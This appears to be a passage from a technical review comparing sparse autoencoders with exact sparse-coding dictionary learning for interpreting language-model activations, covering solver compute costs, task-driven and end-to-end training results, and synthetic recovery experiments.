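*Stop Probing, Start Coding* used 200 steps per input to evaluate its codes on this model. That takes 400 times the computation of an SAE encoder, or about as much as six forward passes of the model.

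The same paper recommends computing the Gram matrix DᵀD in advance, so that each step needs one matrix multiplication instead of two. This reduces the work only if the dictionary has fewer than twice as many atoms as dimensions. Here it has seven times as many, and the Gram matrix has 268 million entries, so a step using it takes 3.6 times as much computation as a step using D and Dᵀ.

The Gram matrix becomes useful again if the solver skips zero coefficients. With 50 nonzero coefficients, a step uses only 50 of its columns and takes about 1.6 million operations. But early FISTA iterates can have many more nonzero coefficients than the final code, and GPUs are better at large dense multiplications than at looking up different columns for each input. The matrix also takes about 1.1 gigabytes to store and 1.2 trillion operations to compute, and it has to be recomputed whenever the dictionary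 changes during training.

### The cost of the gradient

Once the solver has found the code, computing the implicit gradient takes little work. With 50 active atoms, forming the 50-by-50 matrix M takes about 12 million operations, and solving the system takes less than 0.1 million. The outer products that turn β into a dictionary gradient add less than a million if the program computes only the active columns. Together, these calculations take less than a tenth of the work of one FISTA step. Even with 500 active atoms, forming M takes about as long as eight steps. Most of the computation in bilevel training therefore goes into finding the code, and a researcher who already trains with exact codes can add the implicit gradient with almost no extra computation.

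Unrolling takes more time and memory. Malézieux and colleagues measured their 1.5-fold slowdown per gradient step on a dictionary of only 50 atoms, where fixed overheads probably took up much of the time. At the size of Gemma-2-2B, a dense backward step needs about twice as many operations as a forward step, so the slowdown could be closer to threefold.

The memory needed for unrolling grows with the number of steps. One code of 16,384 coefficients takes 64 kilobytes in single precision, so a batch of 2,048 tokens takes 0.13 gigabytes. Alternating minimization and the implicit method need only the final codes. Unrolling 200 steps requires storing 200 sets of codes, which take 27 gigabytes, plus anything else the software saves for backpropagation. With 40 steps, the codes take 5.4 gigabytes. Malézieux and colleagues compared gradients on much smaller problems, and unrolling ISTA to convergence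 still took too much memory, so they unrolled FISTA instead.

Updating the Jacobian alongside the solver avoids storing the codes. This works for small dictionaries, but with 16,384 atoms the full Jacobian has about 600 billion entries per input.

Another way to save the memory is to avoid differentiating through the solver when learning the dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* does this with BeFOND, a model that has no encoder and finds each code by iteration. Its codes are probabilities that each feature is present, not lasso coefficients. An earlier version of the framework learned its dictionary by backpropagating through the whole inference process. BeFOND instead holds the inferred code fixed and updates the dictionary by an explicit formula.

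### Measured times on images and brain recordings

Two experiments by Malézieux and colleagues show how much time approximate codes can save. In the first, they learned a dictionary to denoise an image. Learning with 20 unrolled FISTA steps converged in 80 seconds, while standard dictionary learning, with 1,000 FISTA steps per code, took 600 seconds. Most of this saving must come from the shorter solve, since unrolling makes each gradient step slower when the number of solver steps is the same. It would have been useful to time alternating minimization with 20 steps as well.

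The second experiment used the six minutes of 204-channel magnetoencephalography described earlier. The configurations that agreed best with the established solver took around 100 seconds, compared with around 1,400 for that solver. Here too, the methods differed in more than unrolling, because the faster one computed codes for short windows of the recording at each step, whereas the established solver works through the whole dataset.

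An SAE is faster still on small problems. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) timed several methods on 8-by-8-pixel image patches, with 2,000 samples and 400 training iterations. A JumpReLU SAE took 3.1 seconds. CRsAE, an autoencoder whose encoder unrolls a sparse coding solver, took 32 seconds and ended with nearly the same reconstruction error. K-SVD, a classical method that alternates between finding codes and refitting the atoms one at a time, took 661 seconds. That is more than 200 times as long as the SAE, but much of the gap may be due to the implementation.

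### Classical dictionary learning on language models

Much of K-SVD's slowness was avoidable. In *DB-KSVD*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) rewrote the algorithm for language model activations. A full run on 2.6 million activation vectors from Gemma-2-2B, with 4,096 atoms and 20 active atoms per input, took about 8 minutes on a cloud machine with 128 parallel workers. Extrapolating from timings on a smaller problem, they estimate that the original algorithm would have taken over 30 days for the same run.

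DB-KSVD finds codes by matching pursuit, which picks the atom that best matches the residual, subtracts its contribution and repeats. The usual implementation compares the new residual with every atom at each step. Valentin and colleagues instead compute DᵀD and the inner products DᵀX in advance for a whole batch of activations X. After each pick, the program updates the inner products by subtracting a multiple of one column of DᵀD. For 16,384 atoms, this update takes about 33,000 operations, compared with 75 million for a new comparison. Almost all the remaining work is in the two matrix products. With batches of 65,536 vectors, finding a code with 20 atoms takes roughly 100 million operations per vector, not much more than an SAE encoder pass. Valentin and colleagues report that encoding typically takes under a millisecond per input.

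The other half of the algorithm updates the atoms. For each atom, it collects the inputs that use the atom and finds the direction that best fits what the other atoms leave unexplained. The original K-SVD updates one atom at a time. DB-KSVD updates as many atoms at once as there are workers, then shares the results before starting the next group. It also computes only the leading direction, using a fast iterative method, instead of a full singular value decomposition.

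These are the running times for one batch of 65,536 vectors on the CPU machine:

| Active atoms per input | 4,096 atoms | 16,384 atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.5 s | 17 s |
| 40 | 11 s | 22 s |
| 80 | 338 s | 42 s |

The time sometimes rises abruptly. With 4,096 atoms, going from 40 to 80 active atoms made a batch 31 times slower. Valentin and colleagues explain that in a small dictionary each atom then appears in many more inputs, so the matrices in the update step become much larger. The program also used about 80 gigabytes of memory.

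These timings show that per-input inference can be practical at this scale, but they do not measure how long exact lasso codes take to compute, because matching pursuit is a greedy method that does not solve the lasso. Matching pursuit also leaves less work for a GPU to do in parallel, since each pick depends on the previous one. In the tests with 65,536 vectors, adding a GPU made DB-KSVD slower. It helped only with batches of about a million vectors, where it sped up the method by a factor of up to 10.

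*Stop Probing, Start Coding* measured the running time of dictionary learning with FISTA on synthetic data. Up to 1,000 atoms, the method took about as long as training an SAE, but beyond that its running time rose steeply, to as much as 6,000 seconds. The paper also trained FISTA dictionaries on language models and reports that running time was not a limitation there. On Pythia-70M, a small model with 512 dimensions per layer, it used 2,048 atoms, 100 FISTA steps per code and only 50,000 training tokens. By our count, one pass over those tokens takes about 20 trillion operations, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. Such a short run gives little evidence of how long the method would take on the much larger numbers of tokens usually used to train SAEs.

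### Ways to shorten the solve

The simplest way to reduce the number of solver steps is to start from a better code than zero. In the two-atom example, ISTA takes 11 steps from zero to bring the code for the input (1, 0) within 0.001 of the exact one. Starting from the trained encoder's output, (0.9375, 0), it takes four, because that code already has the right support.

*Accelerating Hierarchical Sparse Predictive Coding with Hybrid Amortized Inference* (Fujita, 2026) tested this idea on a model with two layers of sparse codes, in which the second layer's code has to reconstruct the first's. An encoder modelled on LISTA estimates both codes, and a few ISTA steps then correct them. Fujita treats the dictionaries as constants during these steps, so training backpropagates through the steps only to update the encoder, which learns to produce good starting points.

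On one CPU thread, the encoder alone took about 0.03 milliseconds per image. Adding one to seven correction steps raised this to between 0.07 and 0.37 milliseconds, while 100 steps of ISTA took several milliseconds. With a one-stage encoder, the corrected codes gave a lower loss than the encoder alone on all three main image datasets, and most of the improvement came in the first few steps. Adding encoder stages was less effective than adding correction steps. On a dataset of clothing images, one encoder stage with five corrections had a loss of 5.457, while five stages with one correction had a loss of 5.474 but ran about twice as fast.

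The timings use untrained networks and process one image at a time, so they are weak evidence about speed on large batches on a GPU. The dictionaries are also small. The first has 256 atoms for images of 784 or 1,024 pixels, so its atoms need not overlap. An encoder's first guess could be much worse for a dictionary with seven times as many atoms as dimensions.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* found less benefit from warm starts. After 100 solver steps, codes that started from an SAE's output were as good as codes that started from zero, as expected, because the lasso is convex and both runs had converged. With 10 steps or fewer, starting from the SAE's output gave a modest advantage for TopK SAEs and almost none for other types. The result probably differs from Fujita's partly because these encoders had not been trained to work with a solver.

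Starting from an SAE's dictionary helped more, at least on small problems. It saved roughly 20 to 50 rounds of dictionary updates with 100 atoms, but the advantage disappeared with 5,000 or more.

Active-set solvers save work by solving the lasso on a small group of candidate atoms, checking whether any other atom violates the optimality conditions, adding those that do and solving again. A step on 50 candidates takes about 0.5 million operations, 300 times fewer than a step on the whole dictionary. Only the checks involve every atom, and each takes 75 million operations. If five checks were enough, the whole solve would take less than half a billion operations instead of 30 billion, and the code would still be exact. However, each input has its own set of candidates, which again makes it hard to use a GPU fully. FISTA does more arithmetic but applies the same dense multiplication to a whole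 batch.

A larger λ also shortens the solve, but it increases shrinkage, so one should not choose λ for speed alone.

### Training cost and inference cost

Training happens only once. For an SAE with 16,384 atoms, one dense training step takes about 0.4 billion operations per token, including backpropagation. Producing the activations takes about 2 billion more if they come from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, as in several of these studies. Dictionary learning needs the same activations, and 100 FISTA steps per code add 15 billion operations, for a total of about 17 billion per token, compared with 2.4 billion for the SAE. The solver therefore takes 200 times as many operations as the encoder pass it replaces, but the whole training run takes only about seven times as many as the SAE's.

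*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained on about 500 million tokens. At a sustained 100 trillion operations per second, which is realistic for a good data-centre GPU, such a run would take a little over 3 hours with an SAE and about a day with 100 steps of FISTA. With 40 steps, which was enough in the synthetic tests of Malézieux and colleagues, FISTA would take about 11 hours. Real runs are often slower than these estimates. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* reports around 24 hours on one A100 GPU to train an SAE on a language model.

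The number of training tokens can affect total computation more than the number of operations per token. BeFOND, with a dictionary of 524,000 atoms, trained on about 6 million tokens to match the probing scores of SAEs of the same size from Gemma Scope, a public collection. Those SAEs had trained on 8 billion tokens. If each BeFOND inference step took as many operations as a FISTA step, BeFOND could use over 3,000 steps per token before its training took more operations than theirs. But the SAEs may have reached the same scores long before the end of their training.

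Inference must be repeated with every use, unlike training, and O'Neill and colleagues make this distinction when they compare methods by operation count. If the dictionary is already known, a per-input solver needs no training, but it uses more compute than an encoder for each input. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE encoder adds about 1.5 percent to the compute of a forward pass, while 200 FISTA steps make the total seven times as large. This would be hard to justify for monitoring every token of a deployed model, but for a research study of a million tokens it takes only about five minutes at the same GPU rate.

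One could also use the solver only during training, by learning a dictionary with it and then training an encoder to predict the solver's codes, as Gregor and LeCun did with LISTA. With a one-layer encoder, inference would take as little compute as with an SAE, but it would again have an amortization gap. Frozen-dictionary inference does the opposite. It keeps training compute low and runs the solver only on the inputs that a researcher wants to study closely.

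## Supervised experiments with task-driven dictionaries

Once a solver has found the exact codes, the implicit gradient takes little extra computation. Nearly all the evidence on whether it leads to better dictionaries comes from supervised learning, where the code is the input to a classifier or regression model and the outer loss is that model's error. This loss depends on the dictionary only through the code, so without the implicit gradient the labels could not affect the dictionary's training.

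### The training procedure

Mairal and colleagues start with a dictionary trained without labels on the ordinary objective. They compute the codes of the training data and fit a linear classifier to those codes, which is a convex problem. Then they train the dictionary and the classifier together. In each iteration, they draw a batch of labelled examples, find their exact codes with LARS, compute β and update both the dictionary and the classifier with one projected gradient step.

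The step size stays constant for the first tenth of the run and then shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the iteration number. Its initial value is whichever of several candidates gives the lowest validation error after a few hundred iterations. A batch size of 200 worked well in all the experiments.

### Handwritten digits

The clearest results are for two collections of handwritten digits. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 28 by 28 pixels and 10,000 test images. USPS has 7,291 training images of 16 by 16 pixels and 2,007 test images. Mairal and colleagues trained a separate dictionary and classifier for each digit, to distinguish it from the other nine, and expanded the training set with copies of its images shifted by one pixel. Each run computed 8 million exact sparse codes over 40,000 iterations.

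| Test error (%) | 50 atoms | 100 atoms | 200 atoms | 300 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, unsupervised dictionary | 5.27 | 3.92 | 2.95 | 2.36 |
| MNIST, task-driven dictionary | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| USPS, unsupervised dictionary | 8.02 | 6.03 | 5.13 | 4.58 |
| USPS, task-driven dictionary | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.88 | 2.84 |

With 300 atoms, training on the labels reduces misclassified MNIST images from 236 to 54. On both datasets, 50 task-driven atoms do better than 300 unsupervised ones. Both kinds of dictionary use exact codes in training and testing, so the improvement comes from the gradient through the code.

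The experiment doesn't show that exact codes are better than an encoder's. A convolutional network, which computes its features in one forward pass, had already reached an error rate of 0.60 percent on MNIST, about the same as the best dictionary's. On USPS, the best earlier method had an error rate of 2.4 percent, slightly lower than any of the dictionaries achieved.

Mairal and colleagues also tried a mixed outer loss for when few images have labels. It weights the classification error by 1 − μ and the ordinary objective, which needs no labels, by μ. They started training with μ = 1 and lowered it in steps of 0.1. With 300 labelled digits, the lowest error over all values of μ was 5.81 percent, compared with 7.18 percent for the convolutional network. The network did slightly better with 1,000 and 5,000 labels.

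### Halftones, paintings and compressed measurements

The other experiments gave smaller gains. One task was to recover a greyscale image from a halftone, a version made only of black and white dots. Mairal and colleagues trained 500 atoms on 9 million pairs of 10-by-10 patches, without giving the method any information about how halftoning works. On eight test images, it did better than the best earlier algorithm on six, equally well on one and worse on one. The average improvement was only about 0.14 decibels, and they did not compare the method with an unsupervised dictionary.

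Another task used eight paintings by Pieter Bruegel the Elder and five imitations. Given one authentic painting and one imitation, the method classified small patches of each and chose the authentic one by majority vote. The task-driven dictionary classified 54.0 percent of patches correctly and the unsupervised one 51.9 percent, with uncertainties of about 2 points each. After voting, the task-driven dictionary was right on all 40 possible pairs and the unsupervised one on 39. A difference of one pair is no evidence that either is better, especially since the pairs reuse the same 13 paintings.

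The compressed sensing experiment is the most informative about stability. The method receives only a few linear measurements of a 10-by-10 patch and has to reconstruct the whole patch. The gradient can train the measurements as well as the dictionary. These are the errors with 20 measurements, as a percentage of the patch's squared length:

| Measurements | Dictionary | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
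| Random | Unsupervised | 35.4 |
| Random | Task-driven | 34.5 |
| Trained, from a random start | Task-driven | 21.4 |
| Principal components | Unsupervised | 19.7 |
| Trained, from principal components | Task-driven | 19.4 |

Training the measurements helps much more than training the dictionary. But principal component analysis, a standard method that needs no gradient through the sparse code, finds better measurements than training from a random start does, and further training improves them only slightly.

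### When the theory's condition mattered

Mairal and colleagues set λ₂ to zero in every other experiment, but compressed sensing needed the positive λ₂ that the theory requires.

The sizes of the dictionaries may explain this. For MNIST, there were at most 300 atoms in 784 dimensions, and for the paintings 100 atoms in 432. In compressed sensing, there were 100 to 400 atoms in only 5 to 40 dimensions, one for each measurement. With so many atoms per dimension, the active ones are more likely to be nearly linearly dependent, which makes M⁻¹ large. The halftone dictionary also had more atoms than dimensions and trained without trouble, but its λ was large, which keeps supports small. Dictionaries for language models typically have several times more atoms than dimensions, so the digit experiments are not good evidence that λ₂ = 0 is safe for them.

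Sun, Nasrabadi and Tran (2015), in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning for Hyperspectral Image Classification with Structured Sparsity Constraints*, also set λ₂ to zero. They classified pixels in images that record many wavelengths, and argued that D_ΛᵀD_Λ is always invertible because there are far fewer active atoms than dimensions. This makes invertibility likely but does not guarantee it, since two atoms can be identical in any number of dimensions. They also observed that when atoms are strongly correlated, pixels of the same class can have completely different codes. They therefore made neighbouring pixels have similar codes, in one version by requiring them to share a support, and reported better classification than with the plain task-driven method.

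### Predicting cancer survival

Blondel and colleagues tested a task-driven dictionary on a small dataset of the activity of 1,000 genes in the tumours of 299 breast cancer patients. Of these patients, 200 had survived for at least five years and 99 had died within five. The dictionary had ten atoms, and about half of the codes' coefficients were nonzero. They scored the model by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random patient from one group above a random patient from the other, so guessing gives 50 percent.

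| Method | Mean AUC (%), with 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Task-driven dictionary | 73.2 ± 2.1 |
| Ridge logistic regression on all genes | 72.4 ± 2.8 |
| Lasso logistic regression on all genes | 71.6 ± 2.0 |
| Unsupervised dictionary, then logistic regression | 68.3 ± 2.3 |

The intervals for the two dictionaries do not overlap. If we treat the means as independent, they differ by about three standard errors, which is reasonable evidence that training on the labels helped. The interval for the task-driven dictionary lies almost entirely within that of ridge regression, and their means differ by 0.8 points, less than half a standard error. These two methods are therefore competitive, but we cannot say that either is more accurate.

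Even the difference between the dictionaries is less certain than the intervals suggest. The intervals come from ten random splits of the same 299 patients, with about 60 in each test set. Because the splits share many patients, the intervals describe variation within this group better than they predict results in a new one. Blondel and colleagues also used an elastic net for one dictionary and a lasso for the other.

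The task-driven classifier takes ten coefficients as input instead of the 1,000 gene measurements that logistic regression uses. However, each coefficient can depend on all 1,000 genes, so a hospital would still have to measure them all.

### A language model's output as the task

For interpretability, the task does not need human labels. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and a dictionary can learn to preserve those probabilities. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs this way. Their method replaces the activation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and runs the remaining layers as usual. The loss is

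KL(ŷ, y) + φ‖z‖₁

where y is the model's original output distribution, ŷ is its output after the replacement, and φ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are identical. The model's own weights stay fixed.

Training an SAE on a KL term is the amortized counterpart of task-driven dictionary learning. Backpropagation through the later layers gives v, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the reconstruction. For an active atom d_j with coefficient z_j and encoder weights w_j, the gradient is z_j v for the atom and (d_jᵀv + φ)x for the encoder weights. With an exact code, there would be no encoder weights, and the dictionary gradient would include implicit terms for how the coefficients readjust when an atom moves. An SAE's code stays the same when only the decoder changes, so training has to adjust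 the encoder separately.

Braun and colleagues worried that the modified model might produce the same output through different computations in the later layers, so they also trained SAEs with an added penalty on the squared error of the activations at every later layer. The table compares three SAEs from the middle of GPT-2 small, whose original next-token loss was 3.139.

| SAE trained to preserve | Active atoms per token | Atoms in use | Increase in next-token loss |
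|---|---|---|---|
| The activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| The output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| The output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Training on the output more than halved the number of active atoms needed for the same loss. This training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but the extra compute doesn't explain the improvement, because ordinary SAEs hardly improved with twice the data or a larger dictionary. Atoms trained on the output were less similar to their nearest neighbours in the same dictionary, which suggests less feature splitting. In automated tests, the atoms of the third kind of SAE were at least as easy to explain as those of ordinary SAEs.

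With the output-only SAE, the model did reach its output by a different route, and activations at all later layers were much further from the original ones. The SAE's atoms also differed greatly across random seeds, while those of the other two kinds were similar. Many dictionaries can apparently produce nearly the same output, and the KL loss alone does not determine which of them training finds. The added penalty mostly solved both problems and kept most of the gain in sparsity.

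### Selecting features or bending them

The argument for a task loss is that reconstruction error weights each part of an activation by its size, regardless of its effect on the output. A large component that later layers ignore can take up many atoms, while a small one that changes the prediction can get none. The GPT-2 results support this, as does the digit experiment, in which 50 task-driven atoms did better than 300 atoms trained without a task loss. Training on the model's outputs works if the aim is to explain them with as few features as possible.

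The opposing argument is that the loss changes the atoms, not only which features they represent. Suppose a layer has separate directions for "dog" and "cat", but later layers use only their sum, to predict words about pets. A single "pet" atom would preserve the output exactly. It would give a correct and shorter explanation of the prediction but misdescribe what the layer represents. It would also mislead anyone who intervened on the atom expecting to change only the model's representation of dogs.

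Later work suggests that much of the improvement in the output loss requires no new dictionary. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction loss and added a KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the increase in next-token loss by 20 to 50 percent. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat training on the mixed loss from the start, except with the sparsest codes. Mairal and colleagues also trained without the task first.

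Karvonen found that very simple corrections, including a rank-2 change to the SAE's weights, captured more than half of the gain. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) leaves the SAE unchanged and adapts the language model to it, which also lowers the output loss. Since the loss can fall without any change to the atoms, a lower output loss is weak evidence that the atoms are closer to the features the model uses.

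SAEs that Karvonen trained on the mixed loss from the start had about the same next-token loss as the others but did notably worse on several tests of their features, including absorption and how selectively one can change the model's behaviour. This is possibly because end-to-end training has to process tokens in text order, so the examples in a batch are correlated. Larger batches made little difference in the short final phase, but Karvonen did not test them in full end-to-end training. He also notes that the tests may favour tidy features over the ones the model uses.

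Huang, Choi and colleagues found another weakness of the KL loss in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), where they trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with up to 144 million tokens. For the SAEs trained on KL, automated explanations of the atoms stopped improving after about 72 million tokens, and the atoms became worse at capturing facts about the user, such as marital status. Ordinary SAEs with 50 active atoms gained more from additional data and active atoms. Huang and colleagues suggest that the KL loss may be too easy to satisfy, which would leave little to learn from further training.

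Using information about the task can also produce reconstructions that give a lower task loss than the original activations. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) select for each token the layer whose activation matters most for predicting the next token, and train one SAE on the selected activations. With 64 active atoms, replacing the original activations in Llama-3.2-1B with the SAE's reconstructions lowered the next-token loss by 0.20, whereas an ordinary SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the improvement to the SAE removing components that are irrelevant to the prediction.

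A faithful copy of an activation should leave the model's predictions unchanged, including its mistakes, when it replaces the original. If the model predicts better after the replacement, it is no longer the model being explained. In the main experiments, the method also uses the correct next token to choose the layer, even at test time, so the choice may leak information about the answer. The KL loss of Braun and colleagues does not reward better predictions, because it compares the output with the model's original output rather than with the correct token.

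Keeping a reconstruction term has little effect on output loss. In Karvonen's comparison, training on KL alone gave almost the same output loss as training on the mixture, but a much larger reconstruction error. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that even an SAE trained only on reconstruction can preserve the model's predictions well before its atoms have settled. On Gemma-2-2B, SAEs trained on 50 million tokens preserved predictions almost as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 29 percent of their atoms closely matched an atom in the larger run. With 5 million tokens, 2 percent of atoms matched, although the predictions were only modestly worse.

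### The missing experiment

We found no study that trains a dictionary on language model activations with implicit gradients through the lasso. In the closest work, end-to-end SAEs have the outer loss but use a one-pass encoder. The FISTA dictionaries in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* have accurate lasso codes, but their training uses the ordinary objective, for which the implicit gradient adds nothing. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) builds its dictionary from the activations themselves instead of training atoms by gradient descent. When the current dictionary reconstructs an activation too poorly, it adds that activation, scaled to length 1, as a new atom.

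A direct test would train dictionaries on the same output loss in three ways: with an SAE encoder, with exact codes held fixed during each update, and with exact codes and the implicit gradient. Comparing the first two would measure the effect of exact codes, and comparing the last two would measure the effect of the gradient through them. The comparisons should use equal numbers of active atoms, because an outer loss without a sparsity penalty could make codes denser even at a fixed λ. The compressed sensing results suggest starting with a positive λ₂.

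Compute is a weaker objection to the exact method here than in ordinary dictionary learning. Karvonen estimates that training on the output takes about as much computation as four forward passes of the model, or 20 billion operations per token for Gemma-2-2B. One hundred FISTA steps would add 15 billion, so the exact method would need less than twice as much computation as an end-to-end SAE, compared with about seven times as much as an SAE on the reconstruction objective.

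Exact codes may also lead to different atoms from those of an end-to-end SAE, because an exact lasso code has to reconstruct the activation x as well as the dictionary and the penalty allow, whatever the outer loss. The norm of its reconstruction error can never exceed that of x, because otherwise a code of zeros would have a lower objective. An end-to-end SAE has no such limit and can output any vector that leads to the right prediction. Exact codes might therefore keep the model's computation closer to the original without a separate penalty on later layers. But the limit is loose, and a task loss could still change the atoms considerably.

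## Synthetic experiments with a known dictionary

Since nobody knows a language model's true features, researchers also test these methods on synthetic data. The experimenter chooses a dictionary D\*, draws sparse codes z\* and computes the vectors x = D\*z\*. A method given only x estimates the atoms and codes, and the experimenter can measure the errors in each. The experimenter can also give the method part of the answer, such as the true dictionary, to find out which part of the problem it fails at.

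The usual score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). To compute it, one correlates every learned coefficient with every true one across many inputs, finds the best one-to-one matching, and averages the absolute correlations of the matched pairs. A score of 1 means the learned codes match the true ones up to the order and scale of the features. Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the MCC is largely insensitive to the shrinkage in lasso codes. It also doesn't distinguish wrong atoms from a bad encoder, since either can lower the score.

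Researchers therefore score the dictionary too, usually by the average cosine similarity between matched atoms. Some papers, including *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), also call this score MCC. Below, "MCC" always means the score for codes, and "atom similarity" means the score for the dictionary.

### Giving away the codes or the dictionary

O'Neill and colleagues tested their amortization-gap theorem in three versions of an experiment. The data had 16 features in 8 dimensions, with exactly 3 features active in each input.

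In the first version, the encoders were trained with the true codes as targets. An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units reached an MCC about 0.1 higher than an SAE's one-layer encoder, and the gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions. The dictionary played no part, so the difference comes from the encoder alone. The theorem does not give the size of this gap, but the experiment measures it on one kind of data.

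In the second version, the methods were given the dictionary but not the codes. The encoder with a hidden layer scored nearly 10 percent higher than the SAE encoder, and optimizing the code separately for each input scored highest.

In the third version, the methods had to learn both the codes and the dictionary from 1,024 training vectors. Sparse coding, which optimizes a code for each input during training and testing, beat the SAE by over 10 percent on codes and by about 10 percent on the dictionary. The larger encoder learned an equally good dictionary but worse codes. O'Neill and colleagues also tried frozen-dictionary inference, which optimizes codes for the dictionary the SAE had learned. Its MCC was about the same as the SAE's, although the same procedure had performed best with the true dictionary.

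Sparse coding kept its lead over the SAE for nearly all numbers of features and dimensions, and the lead was larger where compressed sensing predicts that recovery is possible. In the third version, all methods did worse when some features were much more common than others. Their MCC was 0.5 to 0.6 instead of 0.7 to 0.8, and sparse coding's lead shrank.

The sparse coding in these comparisons was approximate. It optimized the codes and the dictionary together by gradient descent, and none of its coefficients became exactly zero. When O'Neill and colleagues switched to LARS, which solves the lasso exactly, the scores for both codes and dictionary rose clearly. The main comparison may therefore understate the benefit of exact codes. It may also understate what SAEs can do, because it left out newer types such as TopK.

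The signs of the coefficients could also affect the scores. The paper describes coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, so half of them are negative, but a ReLU encoder cannot output negative numbers. By our calculation, a code that reproduces every positive coefficient and replaces every negative one with zero has an MCC of 0.73. LARS can produce negative coefficients unless it is constrained not to, which might explain part of its advantage.

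### Unfamiliar combinations of features

In those experiments, the test data had the same distribution as the training data. An encoder can do well on such a test by learning which features tend to occur together, without learning to tell them apart. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues therefore withheld some combinations from training. Feature 1 occurred only with features from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with features from the second half in the test data.

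Their smallest example has three features in a plane, like the three-atom example in the background section. Training included features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, and the test paired features 1 and 3. An SAE with an extra encoder layer of 256 units recovered the training combinations almost perfectly, but it got every test input wrong by assigning it one of the supports from training. So a more powerful encoder can close the amortization gap on familiar data and still fail on new combinations. An exact solver does not store past supports, and training can affect its codes only through the dictionary.

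The larger experiments used 5,000 training vectors and between 50 and 10,000 features, with 10 features active at a time. The number of dimensions grew slowly with the number of features and was 47 for 100 features.

FISTA with the true dictionary did well at every size, with an MCC of at least 0.95 on the familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on the withheld ones. It learned nothing from the training data, so the lower figure cannot reflect a failure to generalize. The figure is probably lower because of the make-up of the test set, in which feature 1 is always active and half of the other features never are. A simple classifier using the solver's codes correctly classified whether feature 1's strength was above 0.5 in about 97 percent of the withheld cases.

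Barin-Pacela and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions n. With the true dictionary, FISTA's MCC jumped to nearly 1 once n passed about 2k log(m/k), for k active features out of m. Compressed sensing theory predicts this form but doesn't specify the constant. With a constant of 2, the earlier example of a million concepts, 100 of them active, would need about 1,840 dimensions instead of 920, which is still less than half the width of a typical layer. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from problems with at most 200 features.

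### How many examples a dictionary needs

When the dictionary was unknown, Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned it by alternating between computing FISTA codes and updating the dictionary. With 100 features, the MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 training vectors to about 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off at 0.35 to 0.45, even with 100,000 vectors, and JumpReLU SAEs got worse with more data. On withheld combinations, a classifier that used the FISTA codes was right 88 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for one trained directly on the activations. Classifiers that used the SAE codes did worse than both.

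This success did not carry over to larger dictionaries. With 5,000 training vectors and 10,000 features, the MCC of FISTA dictionary learning fell to about 0.3, no better than that of the SAEs. With 5,000 features, the atoms learned by both methods had a cosine similarity of 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones. By our estimate, the nearest atom in a random dictionary of that size would have a cosine similarity of about 0.3, so neither method had learned much.

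Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that scalable dictionary learning is the main open problem. But their experiment had very little data for its largest dictionaries. If 10 of 10,000 features are active in each of 5,000 vectors, each feature occurs only five times on average, compared with 100 times in the successful run with 100 features and 1,000 vectors. The experiment therefore does not show whether the method failed because the dictionary was large or because each feature had too few examples.

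Later work points to the second explanation. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used a million training vectors with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features each. It tested four dictionary sizes, from 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, each with four degrees of inequality in feature frequency. Even with the largest dictionary, a feature occurred about 4,900 times on average. The paper's method recovered the dictionary and the codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, while SAEs trained on the same data got worse as dictionaries grew and frequencies became more unequal.

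The method, called ConSDL, repeats three steps:

1. Find a nonnegative lasso code for each input with FISTA.
2. Keep the support of that code and refit the active coefficients without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage.
3. Hold the refitted codes fixed and update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, plus a penalty on pairs of very similar atoms that are active together.

ConSDL shows that alternating between updating the codes and the dictionary can work with more than 10,000 atoms. It differs from the earlier FISTA experiment in the amount of data, the refitting and the similarity penalty, so comparing the two does not show which change mattered most.

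### Codes held fixed during dictionary updates

None of these methods uses an implicit gradient through a separate outer loss. O'Neill et al. and Barin-Pacela et al. train the dictionary on the ordinary objective or its reconstruction term. With exact codes, the implicit term would add nothing to the gradient of the ordinary objective.

ConSDL needs a separate argument because its reconstruction loss omits the lasso penalty. With lasso codes, the fixed-code gradient of that loss would be wrong, as the two-atom example showed. Refitting fixes this without implicit differentiation. The refitted code minimizes the reconstruction error on its support, so a small change in the active coefficients has no first-order effect on the loss, and the part of the gradient that passes through the code is zero. In the two-atom example, the refitted code for (1, 0.5) is (0.625, 0.625), which reconstructs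 the input exactly. The gradient is therefore zero, as it should be when the atoms already span the plane.

This argument assumes that the support stays the same. When an atom enters or leaves the support, the refitted coefficients can jump, and neither the fixed-code gradient nor the implicit gradient accounts for this jump.

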